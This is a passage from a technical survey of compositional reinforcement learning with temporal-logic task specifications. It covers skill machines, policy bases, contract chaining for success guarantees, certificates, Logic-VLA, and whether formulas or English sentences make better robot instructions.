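LTL-Transfer has only the skills that its training tasks required. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse et al.) instead constructs the skill needed in each automaton state by combining simpler skills with Boolean operators. Since the ordinary "not" restricts only where the robot ends up, the robot's state also includes a record of violated constraints. If "plant" is a constraint, the record shows whether the robot has stepped on or off a plant since the current skill began. Reaching the coffee machine after stepping on a plant is then a different goal from reaching it without doing so, and the usual operators can separate the two. The program clears the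 record whenever the automaton changes state.

The robot learns extended value functions for these goals in advance. For a new task, value iteration runs over the automaton alone, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. With γ = 0.9, the coffee task has these values:

| Automaton state | Event that advances the task | Plant | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coffee: 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
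| Has coffee | office: 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

In each state, the program sets the event with the highest value as the goal and turns events with value 0 into constraints. It therefore assigns "coffee, no plant touched" to the start state and "office, no plant touched" to the next.

This planner has no information about where things are. It chooses the plan with the fewest events, so it would pick one event 100 steps away over two events five steps apart. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that every task has an optimal skill machine, but their planner may not find it. They prove only that the robot completes the task with the machine the planner does find, assuming that transitions are deterministic and that the robot can bring about every condition on the automaton's transitions from every environment state.

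The running example violates this last condition if a program translates its formula literally. The formula allows the robot to finish in one step at a cell that has both coffee and the office, so the automaton has a direct transition from "start" to "done". The planner gives this transition a value of 1, compared with 0.9 for coffee alone, so the robot would look for a cell that does not exist. In an experiment with the same kind of shortcut, the agent failed from every starting position. The coffee tasks in the paper's main experiment avoid the problem by using "next" to require the office at a later step.

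Another test turned one coffee location into a trap that the agent could not leave. The agent failed whenever it started closer to the trap than to the other coffee location. In both tests, further Q-learning guided by the composed skills found the optimal policy.

The main experiment used an office grid with 120 cells. The robot learned 11 skills over 100,000 steps and then attempted four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while anyone was in the office, and then patrol the four corner rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Over 60 runs, skill machines were close to optimal from the start. Ordinary Q-learning never learned the hardest task in 400,000 steps.

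In a video game with image input, skill machines also achieved close to optimal returns on average, but errors in the learned skills sometimes accumulated and caused failures on the harder tasks. For a simulated robot with continuous controls, the researchers show example routes but no success rates.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot must leave a room and then reach the office. The west door is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the office. The east door is 5 steps away but only 2 steps from the office. A skill trained to leave the room as quickly as possible uses the west door, so the trip takes 13 steps instead of the 7 it would take through the east door. Each skill is the fastest for its own part of the task, but together they take almost twice as long as necessary.

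Researchers call such a plan recursively optimal. A hierarchically optimal plan is the best that the available skills allow, and a globally optimal plan is the best possible with any policy. If the robot's only "leave the room" skill always uses the nearer door, no planner can send it through the east door.

The Logical Options Framework avoids the problem if each door is a separate subgoal, as its theorem requires, because the planner then compares a 13-step route with a 7-step one. When either door will do, a skill machine still has the problem because its composed skill for "west door or east door" goes to the nearer one. With LTL-Transfer, the choice of door depends on the training tasks. A policy learned for "leave the room, then go to the mail room" uses whichever door is better for reaching the mail room.

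### A policy for every trade-off between exits

*Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks* (Kuric, Infante and colleagues, 2024) solves the two-door problem with a method that also works when transitions are random. An exit is a state where a proposition becomes true, and every skill ends when the robot reaches one. Each exit has its own feature, so a policy's successor features give its discounted probability of ending at each exit. The robot learns in advance a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the exits.

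For a new task, the planner calculates how much each exit is worth in each automaton state. Exits that complete the task have weight 1. For any other exit j, the planner repeats the update

w_j(u) ← max over actions a and policies π of [ w(u′) · ψ_π(exit j, a) ]

Here u′ is the automaton state that follows u when the robot reaches exit j, w(u′) is the list of exit weights in that state, and ψ_π gives the successor features of policy π. The weight of an exit is the value the robot can still achieve from there.

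In the two-door example with γ = 0.9, the west door has weight 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the east door has weight 0.9. From the robot's starting position, going west is worth 0.31 and going east is worth 0.59, so the robot goes east.

Kuric and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is globally optimal for any task given as a finite automaton, even with random transitions. The proof requires that the coverage set is complete, that its policies are optimal, and that propositions become true only at exits and only one at a time.

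Their "Double Slit" experiment shows why an agent may need more than one policy per exit when transitions are random. Each step pushes the agent one column to the right. The agent can also move up, down or further right, while a random wind blows it up or down by as many as three cells. Two goals are equally acceptable. The best strategy is to keep moving right and choose a goal as late as possible, when the agent can see where the wind has taken it. The Logical Options Framework has one option for each goal, so it must choose a goal at the start. It took 22.7 steps on average, compared with 19.7 for the policy basis. Araki and colleagues do not list deterministic transitions among the conditions of their theorem, but this result suggests that the theorem requires them.

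The two main test environments were a delivery grid with 225 cells and 4 exits, which required 15 policies, and an office grid with 121 cells and 6 exits, which required 12. Each policy used 8,000 training samples. In both grids, the policy basis reached optimal performance before the Logical Options Framework and ordinary Q-learning.

The office environment had coffee in two places. When the task was to fetch coffee and mail in any order and then go to an office, the Logical Options Framework produced a longer route than necessary. Treating the two coffee locations as separate subgoals should fix this, since Kuric and colleagues note that one policy per exit is enough in deterministic environments.

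The policy basis also needed less planning time because it computed values only at the exits, while the other planner computed them for every cell. Part of this advantage depends on the implementation. Araki and colleagues point out that their planner needs only the costs between the starting position and the subgoals.

In principle, the policy basis can also handle new prohibitions without retraining. If each plant is an exit, the planner gives it weight 0 whenever trampling it would make the task fail, and the optimal policy for those weights avoids the plant. But each plant cell adds an exit, which can make the coverage set much larger. The experiments instead treated obstacles as fixed penalties. Kuric and colleagues suggest that large environments could use an incomplete set, with a bounded loss in performance.

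### Scoring the proposals of a diffusion policy

A planner can also work without a library of separate skills. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses a single diffusion policy that is trained to imitate demonstrations and is never given a specification. A diffusion policy turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, and different noise can lead to different behaviour in the same situation, such as reaching for a light switch or for a drawer.

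A second network, trained on the same demonstrations, takes as input the current state, the propositions true now and a proposed action sequence. It estimates the probability that each proposition will be true after the next change in any proposition, even if that change comes long after the proposed actions end. These estimates guide the robot towards goals such as "the light is on", which is false both when the gripper is just short of the switch and when it is moving away from it.

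The automaton then scores each proposal A:

U(A) = Σ P(q′ | A) · γ^d(q′)

The sum runs over possible next automaton states q′, and d(q′) is the smallest number of transitions from q′ to an accepting state. States from which success is impossible count as 0. The robot executes the proposal with the highest score, updates the automaton and gets new proposals.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot is in the start state of the coffee task. One proposal has an 80% chance of leading to coffee and a 10% chance of hitting a plant. The program treats these probabilities as independent, so it calculates a 72% chance of "has coffee", an 18% chance of no progress and a 10% chance of failure. The score is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.79. A second proposal, with a 50% chance of coffee and no risk of hitting a plant, scores 0.86, so the robot chooses it.

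The score is based only on the next event and counts transitions, not distance, so it does not favor the east door in the two-door example. Zoellner and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy choice cannot guarantee success on every task. They also point out that treating propositions as independent can be inaccurate when a transition depends on a particular combination of them.

In a simulated navigation task, each demonstration led to a single coloured region, but the system completed sequences of one to five regions in all trials. It also succeeded in all trials on three more complex formulas, including a patrol measured over two rounds. DOPPLER, an earlier system that gives the formula to a learned value function, succeeded in 18%, 12% and 60% of trials on those three formulas.

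The next test was CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door. The policy learned from six hours of people freely operating the objects. The system averaged 94.3% success on six instructions that combined several actions, with 50 trials per instruction. TeLoGraF and another system, which both generate whole trajectories, did badly even on single goals. The states they generated always satisfied the goal, such as having the drawer closed, but the actions they generated often failed to achieve it.

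Some rules concern how the robot moves rather than what it achieves, such as keeping the gripper out of a certain region. For these rules, an optional step uses a learned model to predict the robot's motion and adjusts the chosen actions. Averaged over three rules, this step raised the share of attempts that completed the task and obeyed the rule from 14% to 92.7%.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm that had learned from 130 demonstrations of picking up a box of crackers, pouring into one or both of two bowls and putting the box down. They ran four instructions 20 times each, two of which included an added safety rule. The system did substantially better than a method that ranks proposals with hand-designed measures of progress. A fifth instruction required the robot to keep pouring left and then right forever, and it completed three cycles in all five trials.

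## Do guarantees on separate skills survive when the skills are combined?

A planner that puts skills in order also needs the probability that the whole plan will succeed. Testing every plan would take too long, since ten skills can form ten billion sequences of length ten. The alternative is to establish a guarantee for each skill once and use those guarantees to calculate a plan's probability of success.

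Such a guarantee is usually a contract that specifies an entry set of states where the skill may start, an exit set where it should end, a set of unsafe states and a probability p. The contract holds if, from every state in the entry set, the skill has probability at least p of reaching the exit set without passing through an unsafe state. Many versions also set a time limit.

### How contracts chain

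Suppose ten skills each have p = 0.95, and each exit set lies inside the next skill's entry set. The first skill reaches its exit set with probability at least 0.95. From any state there, the second skill succeeds with probability at least 0.95, so both succeed with probability at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and all ten with at least 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. This calculation does not require failures to be independent, because each contract covers every entry state, including whichever one the previous skill produces.

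| Guarantee for each skill | 2 skills | 10 skills | 100 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For a sequence of ten skills to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill must succeed with probability about 0.995. For an endless patrol, a fixed per-skill guarantee below 1 gives no useful bound, because the product of the probabilities shrinks to 0.

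The calculation fails if an exit set extends outside the next entry set. Suppose "fetch coffee" may end anywhere within a metre of the machine, but the contract for "go to the office" only covers starting on the corridor side. If the coffee skill always stops on the other side, where the office skill always runs into a plant, the plan never works, even though both contracts hold. If the coffee skill ends on the corridor side with probability at least 0.8, the bound for the plan is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, but someone has to establish that 0.8 separately.

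An average success rate cannot replace p. A skill that always succeeds from 19 of its 20 entry cells and always fails from the other has an average success rate of 0.95. But if the previous skill always ends in that one cell, the plan always fails.

### Turning one requirement into many

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents a planning and training method based on such contracts. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

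A designer supplies the entry set, exit set and time limit of each skill before any policy exists. Each exit set must lie entirely inside every entry set it overlaps. Otherwise the planner could not determine which skills are available when a skill ends.

The program then builds a high-level model, a small Markov decision process whose actions are the skills. It groups environment states if the same skills can start from them, and it keeps the states that complete the task as a separate goal. In this model, each skill c leads to the group that contains its exit set with probability p_c, and otherwise to a failure state.

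Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill c succeeds with probability at least p_c from each of its entry states, the real system completes the task at least as often as the model predicts. They prove this by following a plan one skill at a time, as in the ten-skill example, and then adding the probabilities of all the routes the plan could take.

The theorem also allows the program to work backwards from a required overall probability, such as 0.95, to the lowest p_c that would be enough:

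minimize Σ p_c, subject to

Σ_c x(u, c) = start(u) + Σ x(u′, c′) · p_c′ for every high-level state u except goal and failure

Σ x(u′, c′) · p_c′ ≥ 0.95 over the skills that end at the goal

Here x(u, c) is the expected number of times the plan runs skill c in state u, and start(u) is 1 for the initial state and 0 otherwise. The right-hand sum in the first constraint runs over skills that lead to u, so the robot must leave each state as often as it enters. x must be non-negative, and p_c must be between 0 and 1.

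The solution contains a plan and a requirement for each skill. For a task with a single route of four skills, each requirement is 0.95^(1/4), or about 0.987. Skills outside the plan start with a requirement of 0, so the program does not spend time training them.

Training then alternates with planning. The program trains the skill furthest below its requirement, measures its success rate and solves the planning problem again. A skill's requirement may not fall below the success rate the skill has already achieved. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its requirement may not exceed that rate either, which can force the planner to choose another route. The process stops when the plan meets the overall requirement or no solution exists.

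### Four labyrinths

The first test was a grid labyrinth with 1,600 states and 12 skills, where touching lava ended the task. Each action had a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action. The shortest route used four skills and passed through rooms with lava. One of these skills needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after the maximum of 500,000 steps. The program then switched to a route around the lava that used five other skills, each needing a success rate of about 0.99.

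The system met its overall requirement of 0.95 in under two million training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because only their system received the entry and exit sets.

In a version with camera images, the lava skill reached 0.94. The model predicted an overall success rate of 0.91, so the program again took the detour. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball by applying forces to it. Each exit set limited the ball's speed as well as its position, because a ball that arrives too fast may be hard for the next skill to control. This system met the requirement after 450,000 steps, while a single policy had not met it after 13 million.

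Neary and colleagues also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms to test whether skills could be reused. The system trained three skills for the first labyrinth, then reused two of them in the second and trained one more. By the fourth, it already had every skill it needed, so it could predict, before taking any steps there, that its plan would meet the requirement. The skills transferred because each policy observed its position relative to its own entry point, and each room worked the same way wherever it was.

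### Measured rates and proved bounds

The theorem requires a lower bound that holds from every entry state. The experiments instead estimated each p_c from 300 runs that started at random entry states, which introduces sampling error. Suppose each of five skills succeeds in 297 of its 300 runs. The measured rates multiply to 0.951, just above the target. But at 95% confidence, each skill's true rate could be as low as 0.974, and five rates of 0.974 multiply to 0.88.

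More runs would reduce this error, but the result would still be an average over entry states rather than a worst case. The rolling ball has infinitely many possible entry states, and a sample could easily miss a few bad ones. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, but they found that the model's predictions closely matched measured success rates in the grid labyrinth, which supports using the estimates for planning.

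Manganaris and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, which proves that a system meets its specification, from falsification, which searches for a counterexample. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

### A certificate for each step

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, replace sampling with proof. Their algorithm, CLAPS, learns each skill's policy together with a certificate, which is a function V over states. The certificate must satisfy four conditions:

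- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in the entry set.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, where λ is greater than 1.
- Outside the exit set, wherever V is at most λ, the policy's next step lowers V on average by at least some fixed amount.

V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, but it would have to rise to λ before the robot could reach an unsafe state. The probability of that is at most 1/λ, because otherwise the average of V would exceed 1. V also cannot keep falling forever, so the skill reaches its exit set safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

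Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound, 1 − γᴺ/λ, where γ is the factor by which V shrinks on average at each step and N is a number of steps too few for V to climb from 1 to λ. With λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee in their test environment would rise from 0.99 to about 0.999.

CLAPS represents a task as an acyclic graph whose edges are reach-avoid problems. It works through the graph from the start, searches for the highest probability it can prove for each edge, and multiplies these probabilities along the best path. The exit region of one edge is the entry region of the next, so the condition for chaining holds by construction. The specification language covers sequences and alternatives of reach-avoid tasks, but not all of LTL.

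The test environment had nine rooms, and random noise disturbed every move. The algorithm could not verify any single policy for the whole journey, but it verified nine shorter trips, with guarantees between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best path used three of these, with guarantees of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guarantee of about 33% for the whole task.

That figure is a proved minimum for how often the robot succeeds, so the actual rate may be higher, and none of the example routes in the paper hits a wall. But the minimum is too low for most uses, even though the robot only had to move through two-dimensional rooms. The proof requires a closed and bounded state space, continuous dynamics, and exact knowledge of the dynamics and the noise distribution. An agent that learns only by trial and error lacks this knowledge.

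Other work splits up the verification of a single controller. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) uses a sequence of certificates to prove that a learned spacecraft controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* breaks the verification of one large network into smaller problems to use less memory. Such methods could help establish a contract for one skill, but chaining the contracts of several skills is a separate step.

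### Any number of turns

The guarantee for a long plan does not shrink if every skill is certain to succeed. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved this kind of guarantee for a simulated racing car. The track could be any sequence of five types of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. The researchers trained one neural controller per type and proved two things:

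- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without a crash and within a bounded number of steps.
- Every exit region leads into the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

The second condition covers all 25 ordered pairs of segment types. Together, the two conditions guarantee that the car completes any finite sequence of segments. Checking a whole track at once would be much harder, because verification tools approximate the car's motion and their errors accumulate over time.

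A separate network has to use 1,081 laser distance readings to guess which segment the car is in. It can guess wrong, for example when a sharp turn still looks like a straight because the corner is out of range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verified the controllers and this network together, without assuming that its guesses were correct.

Another program found candidate entry and exit regions by simulating the car and fitting boxes around the states from which it stayed safe. The verification tool then had to prove that these boxes worked. The result applies to a model with known, deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover random disturbances or differences between the model and a real car.

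### Training for the worst order

A verifier can only confirm that skills fit together if training has produced skills that do. Ivanov and colleagues encouraged this with hand-designed rewards. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, automate it by training the skills against an adversary that chooses what comes next. When a skill ends in state s, its final value is

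V(s) = min over next subtasks σ′ of V(s, σ′)

where V(s, σ′) is the value of starting subtask σ′ from there. A racing car that finishes a turn quickly but facing a wall therefore gets a low value, because the adversary can choose a next segment that is hard from that position.

The researchers prove that a version of Q-learning converges to the optimal values for this game when there are finitely many states and actions. The resulting skills have the highest worst-case reward over all choices of subtasks. For continuous states, the method uses neural networks and has no convergence proof.

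The experiments used sequences of up to five rooms and up to 25 track segments. The new method completed more subtasks than both separately trained skills and two existing methods for training against an adversary. Separately trained skills often ended in positions that made the next subtask harder. In the rooms environment, for example, the robot sometimes left through the left half of a doorway, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach.

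An agent trained on random subtask choices also learned good skills, though it needed more experience. It still valued each exit state by the worst subtask that could come next, so the experiment does not show that random subtask choices alone would be enough. Adversarial training makes compatible skills more likely, but it does not establish a contract, so someone still has to verify or measure the skills' success rates.

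### Contracts for changing conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to systems that may misread their surroundings. It divides a journey into scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light or 20 in the dark. Its contracts concern probability distributions over states, such as "the plane starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9", so they don't need one bound that holds from every state.

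If two scenarios fail with probability at most ε and ε′, and the condition after the first implies the condition required before the second, the pair fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

If the same condition holds before and after every scenario, and each scenario fails with probability at most ε, then a sequence of k scenarios in any order fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound is useful when nobody knows the order in advance, but it can be loose. When the order is known, multiplying matrices that summarize the scenarios gives the exact worst case within the model.

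In one test, a neural network estimated an aeroplane's position on a taxiway from camera images. The table gives the worst-case probability that the plane strays too far from the centre line, if it starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
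| both datasets pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a journey in bright light and far too low for one in the dark.

The other test, a coarse grid model of a racing car, shows why a skill's reliability depends on what came before it. From a centred start, four left turns in a row failed with probability at most 0.338. A right turn, two straights and then a single left turn failed with probability up to 0.514. With a right turn at the end instead, the sequence failed with probability at most 0.060, so nearly all the failures in the version ending in a left turn must have come from that turn. The earlier segments evidently left the car in positions from which it turned left badly.

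These calculations are exact, but the model of the camera or laser system comes from datasets. If a dataset does not represent the conditions the system meets, the calculated probability may not hold.

### Combining skills with "and", "or" and "not"

Running skills in sequence preserves the guarantee on each skill, because each keeps its own policy and only the starting state changes. Combining skills with Boolean operators usually creates a new policy, which the original guarantees do not cover.

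In the earlier example, a robot chooses among three one-way corridors worth (10, 6, 0) for coffee and (0, 6, 10) for mail. Its coffee policy always takes the left corridor, and its mail policy always takes the right one. Suppose a verifier has proved that neither policy ever touches a wet floor. The minimum of the values is (0, 6, 0), so the policy for "coffee and mail" takes the middle corridor. If the floor there is wet and the rewards do not penalize that, the combined policy touches a wet floor every time. Both proofs are still correct, but they cover only the routes that the original policies take.

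The exactness theorem for the Boolean task algebra does not prevent this, because it covers only the task's rewards and not safety rules left out of them. Generalized policy improvement has the same limitation, since its guarantee covers only expected reward.

Some logical combinations preserve guarantees because they leave the policies unchanged. If one policy reaches coffee with probability at least 0.95 and avoids plants with probability at least 0.90, it does both with probability at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85. For "coffee or mail", the robot can pick the skill with the higher guaranteed probability and follow it to the end, but it loses that guarantee if it switches between the two. "Not coffee" requires a policy for avoiding coffee, which a guarantee on reaching coffee doesn't provide.

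In the certificates of Žikelić and colleagues, the values of V in the entry set and the unsafe states do not depend on the policy, but whether V falls on average does. If a combined policy takes a different action in any state where V must fall, the verifier must check whether V still falls on average there.

A more reusable certificate would list, for each state in a safe region, the actions that are certain to keep the robot inside that region. Any policy that starts there and uses only those actions is safe. But two such certificates may conflict. In some state, the certificate for avoiding plants may allow only a step left, while the one for avoiding wet floors allows only a step right. A verifier would then have to find a smaller region in which at least one action always satisfies both rules. GenZ-LTL's safety value plays a similar role, but it is an estimate because it comes from a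 trained network.

| What exists already | When it can be reused | What needs a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | the environment has not changed | whether the new policy satisfies the task |
| Entry and exit contract | the skill runs with the same policy | whether the exit set lies inside the next entry set |
| Certificate for one policy | the policy takes the same actions | the average fall in V wherever an action changes |
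| List of safe actions | the new policy uses only those actions | whether any action remains when lists are combined |
| Measured success rate | starting states have the same distribution | the rate from any new distribution of starting states |

A new prohibition also requires a new check, even if the plan uses only old skills in a familiar order. For example, a contract guaranteeing that a skill fetches coffee without touching plants does not show whether the skill avoids wet floors.

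### Test scores of conditioned policies

Specification-conditioned policies have test scores but no comparable contracts. As Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, LTL2Action and the network of Kuo and colleagues learn to maximize average performance over a distribution of tasks, not performance on the worst task. Their reported scores are also averages over sampled formulas and environment layouts. A score of 0.98 over 50 formulas could mean that one formula always fails and the others always succeed. The average reasonably predicts performance on another formula drawn at random from the same distribution, but a user usually wants the policy to satisfy one particular formula.

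GenZ-LTL comes closest to a design that could have contracts, because its policy treats each subgoal as a separate skill. If each of the 32 subgoals in ZoneEnv had a proven contract, and a shared entry set contained all their exit sets, multiplying the guaranteed success probabilities would give a lower bound on the success probability of any finite sequence of them. In the version where entering purple removes the green zones, no such shared set exists, because "reach green" can't succeed from a state with no green zones left.

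Contracts would be harder to establish for DeepLTL and StructLTL because their policies take later steps as input, along with the current one. The policy can therefore act differently on the way to the coffee depending on what comes next, so a proof about "reach coffee, then the office" does not cover the coffee step of "reach coffee, then the mail room".

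## Is a formula a better instruction than a sentence?

A user could also give the office robot its coffee task in English: "Fetch coffee and bring it to the office, and don't step on any plants." A policy can take either a sentence or a formula as input, and researchers disagree about which is the better instruction.

Researchers who favour formulas mostly cite their advantages for training. A program can check whether a run satisfied a formula, and Vaezipoor and colleagues use LTL's grammar to generate as many training tasks as they need, with no human labels. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that models trained on pairs of sentences and behaviour need enormous datasets and still struggle with long or unfamiliar instructions. With a formal language, the agent only has to learn what the basic symbols refer to, because the rules of the logic determine the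 meaning of every combination. Guo and colleagues add that sentences can be ambiguous. For example, the English version of the coffee task doesn't specify whether the robot may step on plants after the delivery.

One argument for sentences is that people express safety requirements in natural language, while every formal language takes expertise to use correctly (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey). In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) use formulas for safety rules but acknowledge that LTL is less expressive than natural language. Natural language also has an open vocabulary, while even PlatoLTL handles only new values of familiar predicates. A model pretrained on text, images and robot data may already connect a word such as "stapler" to the object.

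Instructions written as sentences can also be checked automatically. In BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball", the simulator can check success because each sentence has an exact meaning defined in code. A language model can also translate a user's sentence into a formula, but the formula may not match what the user meant.

### Adding a formula to a robot model

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives one policy both a sentence and a formula. It starts from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. π0.5 has a vision-language part with 2 billion parameters and a 300-million-parameter "action expert", which generates short sequences of actions from random noise, much as a diffusion policy does. Wang and colleagues first trained π0.5 on 3,000 simulated drone flights without formulas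 to produce the base policy.

Logic-VLA adds a formula in signal temporal logic, such as "stay below two metres for the first ten seconds". Its encoder reads the syntax tree with a graph network based on TeLoGraF's. Before the policy is involved, the encoder learns to help predict a flight's robustness, a number that is positive if the flight satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For the two-metre rule, robustness is 2 minus the drone's greatest height in those ten seconds. The policy then receives the encoded formula alongside the images and the sentence, and trains in two stages:

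1. **Imitation.** The policy learns to copy 8,886 flights, each paired with a formula that it satisfies.
2. **Preference.** The policy learns from 13,494 pairs of flights with the same sentence, the same formula and similar starting conditions. One flight in each pair satisfies the formula and the other violates it.

In the second stage, each flight gets a score q, which measures how much better the current policy reproduces the flight's actions than the first-stage policy did. Training moves β(q⁺ − q⁻) towards a fixed positive target, where q⁺ is the score of the satisfying flight, q⁻ is the score of the violating one, and β sets the scale. The policy could also widen this gap by getting worse at reproducing both flights, as long as it worsened more on the violating one. An extra penalty discourages this whenever q⁺ is negative.

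The tests used six navigation tasks that required the drone to reach regions in a given order, in ten simulated warehouses. Each cell shows how often the drone satisfied the formula, followed by how often it completed the language task.

| Policy | Seen formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no formula | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
| Imitation only | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
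| Imitation plus direct reward for robustness | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Logic-VLA satisfied the formula 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than the base policy, and its success on the language task fell by at most 1.8 points. Rewarding robustness directly also raised satisfaction, but the drone completed far fewer of its tasks.

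The base policy satisfied about half of the formulas by accident, so many of them required little change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues report the success rates for the two goals separately, so on seen formulas the drone could have achieved both in anywhere from 71% to 82% of flights. The formulas also refer only to the drone's coordinates, so the tests do not show whether the policy can connect a symbol such as "shelf" to an object in its camera image.

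### Graph or text?

Wang and colleagues also trained a version that received the formula as text, added to the language instruction. It satisfied 66.5% of formulas seen in training, compared with 82.0% for the graph encoder, and 70.1% of formulas with new numbers, compared with 74.8%.

Both versions received a formula, so this comparison does not test formulas against sentences. A policy given "stay below two metres for the first ten seconds" in English might do better or worse than either version.

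The comparison does not isolate the benefit of the graph either, because only the graph encoder was pretrained to predict robustness. In a separate test of policies trained by imitation alone, this pretraining raised satisfaction from 46.7% to 61.7% on seen formulas and from 53.0% to 59.5% on new numbers. These gains are about as large as the graph's advantage over text, so pretraining could account for most or all of it.

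Logic-VLA did much worse in a later test by another group. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a simulated car and compared it with their own system, GraF-VTA, which also takes images and formulas. With one attempt per task, the adapted Logic-VLA satisfied 1.56% of the formulas and GraF-VTA 17.19%. With 1,024 attempts per task, Logic-VLA succeeded at least once on 27.34% of tasks and GraF-VTA on 64.06%. Because the adaptation was made by developers of a competing system, the result is weak evidence about Logic-VLA's potential, but it shows that the drone results do not transfer easily.

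### The same tasks in language and logic

Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, tested 162 BabyAI tasks, such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball", in both forms:

| Input | Agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| sentence | one network for all tasks | about 80% |
| sentence, translated by GPT-4 into a Boolean expression | composed value functions | 92% |
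| correct Boolean expression | composed value functions | 92% |

GPT-4 had to learn the translation by trial and error. It proposed ten expressions for a sentence, using symbols with uninformative names such as "Symbol_0". The agent tried each expression for 100 episodes, and if one succeeded at least 92% of the time, the program saved it as an example for later prompts. When Cohen and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5, the agent did no better than the single network.

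In the last two rows, writing the task in English did not lower the score once GPT-4 had learned to translate it, at least for sentences built from a few fixed patterns. The lower score in the first row is harder to interpret because the agents differ in more than their input. The composed agent had spent 19 million steps learning to reach every type of object, and it could recombine those skills. It also did about as well on 81 tasks held out from training as on the other 81, while the single network did noticeably worse on the held-out tasks.

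Yang and colleagues compared sentences and formulas as ways to give an agent safety rules. GPT-4 planned 20 tasks in a simulated home under one to five rules, such as "don't go to the kitchen before the bathroom". In one version, the rules were sentences in the prompt. In the other, a program translated them into LTL and tracked them with an automaton. If GPT-4 proposed an action that would break a rule, the program blocked it, explained why and asked for another. The table shows how often the agent obeyed all the rules.

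| Form of the rules | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| no rules given | 38% | 30% |
| sentences | 56% | 56% |
| sentences rewritten by experts to match the formulas | 54% | 62% |
| formulas, translation unchecked | 84% | 94% |
| formulas, checked by experts | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the sentences made little difference, so ambiguity was probably not the main reason GPT-4 broke the rules. The formulas' advantage probably came mostly from enforcement, since the program could read the true state of the home from the simulator and block an action before it happened. Current language models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023 and may follow written rules far better. But a program that blocks violations works regardless of the planner's ability, as long as its formulas and its information about the world are correct.

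Getting correct formulas can be difficult. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that adding a one-sentence constraint to a planning problem halved the performance of four language models, both when the models planned directly and when they wrote a formal problem for a planning program to solve. On *LexiCon*, a benchmark from the same year, language models also planned less successfully as the number of constraints grew.

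None of these experiments changes only the form of the instruction. A direct test would train the same network twice with the same tasks, rewards and preparation, once using formulas and once using English sentences with the same meaning.

### The cost of a labelling function

Formulas also require a labelling function, and Li and colleagues note that researchers nearly always design it by hand for a simulator. In the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, for instance, a program compares the robot's exact position with the boundaries of each zone. A real robot would have to work from its sensors. Zoellner and colleagues add that some rules arise only once the robot is in use and fall outside the vocabulary fixed in training.

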